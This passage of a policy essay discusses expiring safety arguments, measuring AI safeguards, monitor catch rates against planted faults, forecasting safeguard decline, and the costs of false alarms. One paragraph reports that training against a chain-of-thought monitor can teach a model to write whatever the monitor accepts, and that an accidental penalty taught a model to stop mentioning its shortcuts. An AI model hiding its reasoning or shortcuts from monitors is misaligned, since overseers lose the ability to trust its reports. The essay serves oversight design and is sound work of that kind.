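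Anthropic and Google have adopted review schedules, which are a weaker version of this. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and Google reviews its framework at least once a year, but neither company says that an old safety argument lapses if the review is late. Deadlines can also be too short. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced a three-month testing schedule with a longer one because the frequent tests had crowded out more comprehensive testing and work on better methods. Any fixed schedule would miss a sudden drop between one model and the next, so an argument should also expire when the company replaces the model it covers.

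Setting an expiry date requires regularly measuring how well safeguards work. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding weaknesses in its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty program, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met the goal on October 6, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run from April to September. It then took the goal off its roadmap. Anthropic would have to repeat the comparison to detect whether its safeguards are getting weaker as attackers improve.

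Outsiders could take some of these measurements. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for AI legislation. According to the list in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), they include testing, auditing, and evaluators who work inside companies with employee-like access. Such evaluators could track how often a monitor catches planted faults in unreleased models, which nobody outside the company can do now.

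With a minimum level, the company would know when to act on a measurement. Anthropic has already adopted something like this. It promises that its classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous requests and answers) will be at least as robust as the first version it used for this purpose. But it doesn't specify what it would do if they fell short, and it says it can't make guarantees while attackers keep adapting.

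Small tests make minimum levels hard to enforce. Suppose the monitor must catch at least 80% of faults and its true catch rate is 85%. In a test with 50 planted faults, it will score below the minimum about 12% of the time by chance. If the test is run every month, the probability of at least one such false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.88¹², or 78%. With 500 faults in each test, false alarms would be rare, but the tests would cost more.

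Another danger of setting a minimum level for readable reasoning is that developers who train a model until its chain of thought passes may teach it to write whatever the monitor accepts. Google's accidental penalty similarly taught a model to stop mentioning its shortcuts. Developers would therefore have to keep the test separate from training.

Forecasts would give companies time to act before a safeguard fell below the minimum. Google already uses this idea for rising capability, with alert thresholds that should flag when a model may reach a dangerous level before the next full assessment. The same method would work for a falling safeguard. If the minimum catch rate is 75%, the rate falls by 2.5 points a month and tests are three months apart, the alert should go off at 75 + 3 × 2.5, or 82.5%.

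Public forecasting questions could do the same for defenders outside the companies. One useful question is when an open-weight model will first get as far in AISI's simulated network attack as Claude Mythos Preview did in April 2026. The time from April 2026 to that date would be the buffer for that level of skill. AISI plans to keep tracking the gap, so somebody could probably score the forecasts.

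### When the decline does not arrive

Defenders can also lose money by preparing too early. In the earlier example, starting at once instead of waiting six months prevents six months of exposure if the lag is four months, and none if it is 12. Suppose each month of exposure causes $10 million in damage on average, and starting early costs an extra $15 million. Starting early is then worthwhile if the probability of the four-month lag is above 15 ÷ (6 × 10), or 25%. A decline can therefore justify action even when forecasters aren't sure of it, as long as they give a probability.

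Some precautions would have much larger downsides. A government that banned open releases because of Dborin's straight-line projection, which was off by three months, would also have given up real benefits. AISI notes that people can run open-weight models without sending data to the provider, adapt them to special tasks and use them for kinds of safety research that require the weights. Toner adds that a serious attempt to block access indefinitely would need increasingly intrusive surveillance as the cost of a given capability fell.

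False alarms about oversight can waste reviewers' time. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, raising human review from 68% of code changes back to 89% would take about 31% more reviews at the new volume (89 ÷ 68). That might be worthwhile, but the company's records don't yet show a clear rise in serious faults, and a test with planted faults would be a less laborious first step.

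A false alarm about training data, by contrast, can persuade people to do too little. In 2022, Epoch forecast that high-quality text would run out around 2024. If a security agency had concluded that AI progress would stall, and had put off its defenses against AI-assisted attacks until progress resumed, it would have been unprepared for the jump in AI's cyber skills in April 2026. Planners who now expect a shortage around 2028 could make the same mistake. Even if they are right about the date, progress may continue by other means, so it would be unwise to treat scarce text as a safeguard.

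Planners can limit the harm from false alarms by choosing measures that are useful whether or not the predicted threat arrives. Toner's examples, which she offers as illustrations and not as expert advice, include stockpiling protective equipment, detecting disease outbreaks faster and developing vaccines that work against many strains of flu. All of these would also help in a natural pandemic. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has encouraged organizations to invest in basic security, which would also stop some attackers who don't use AI.
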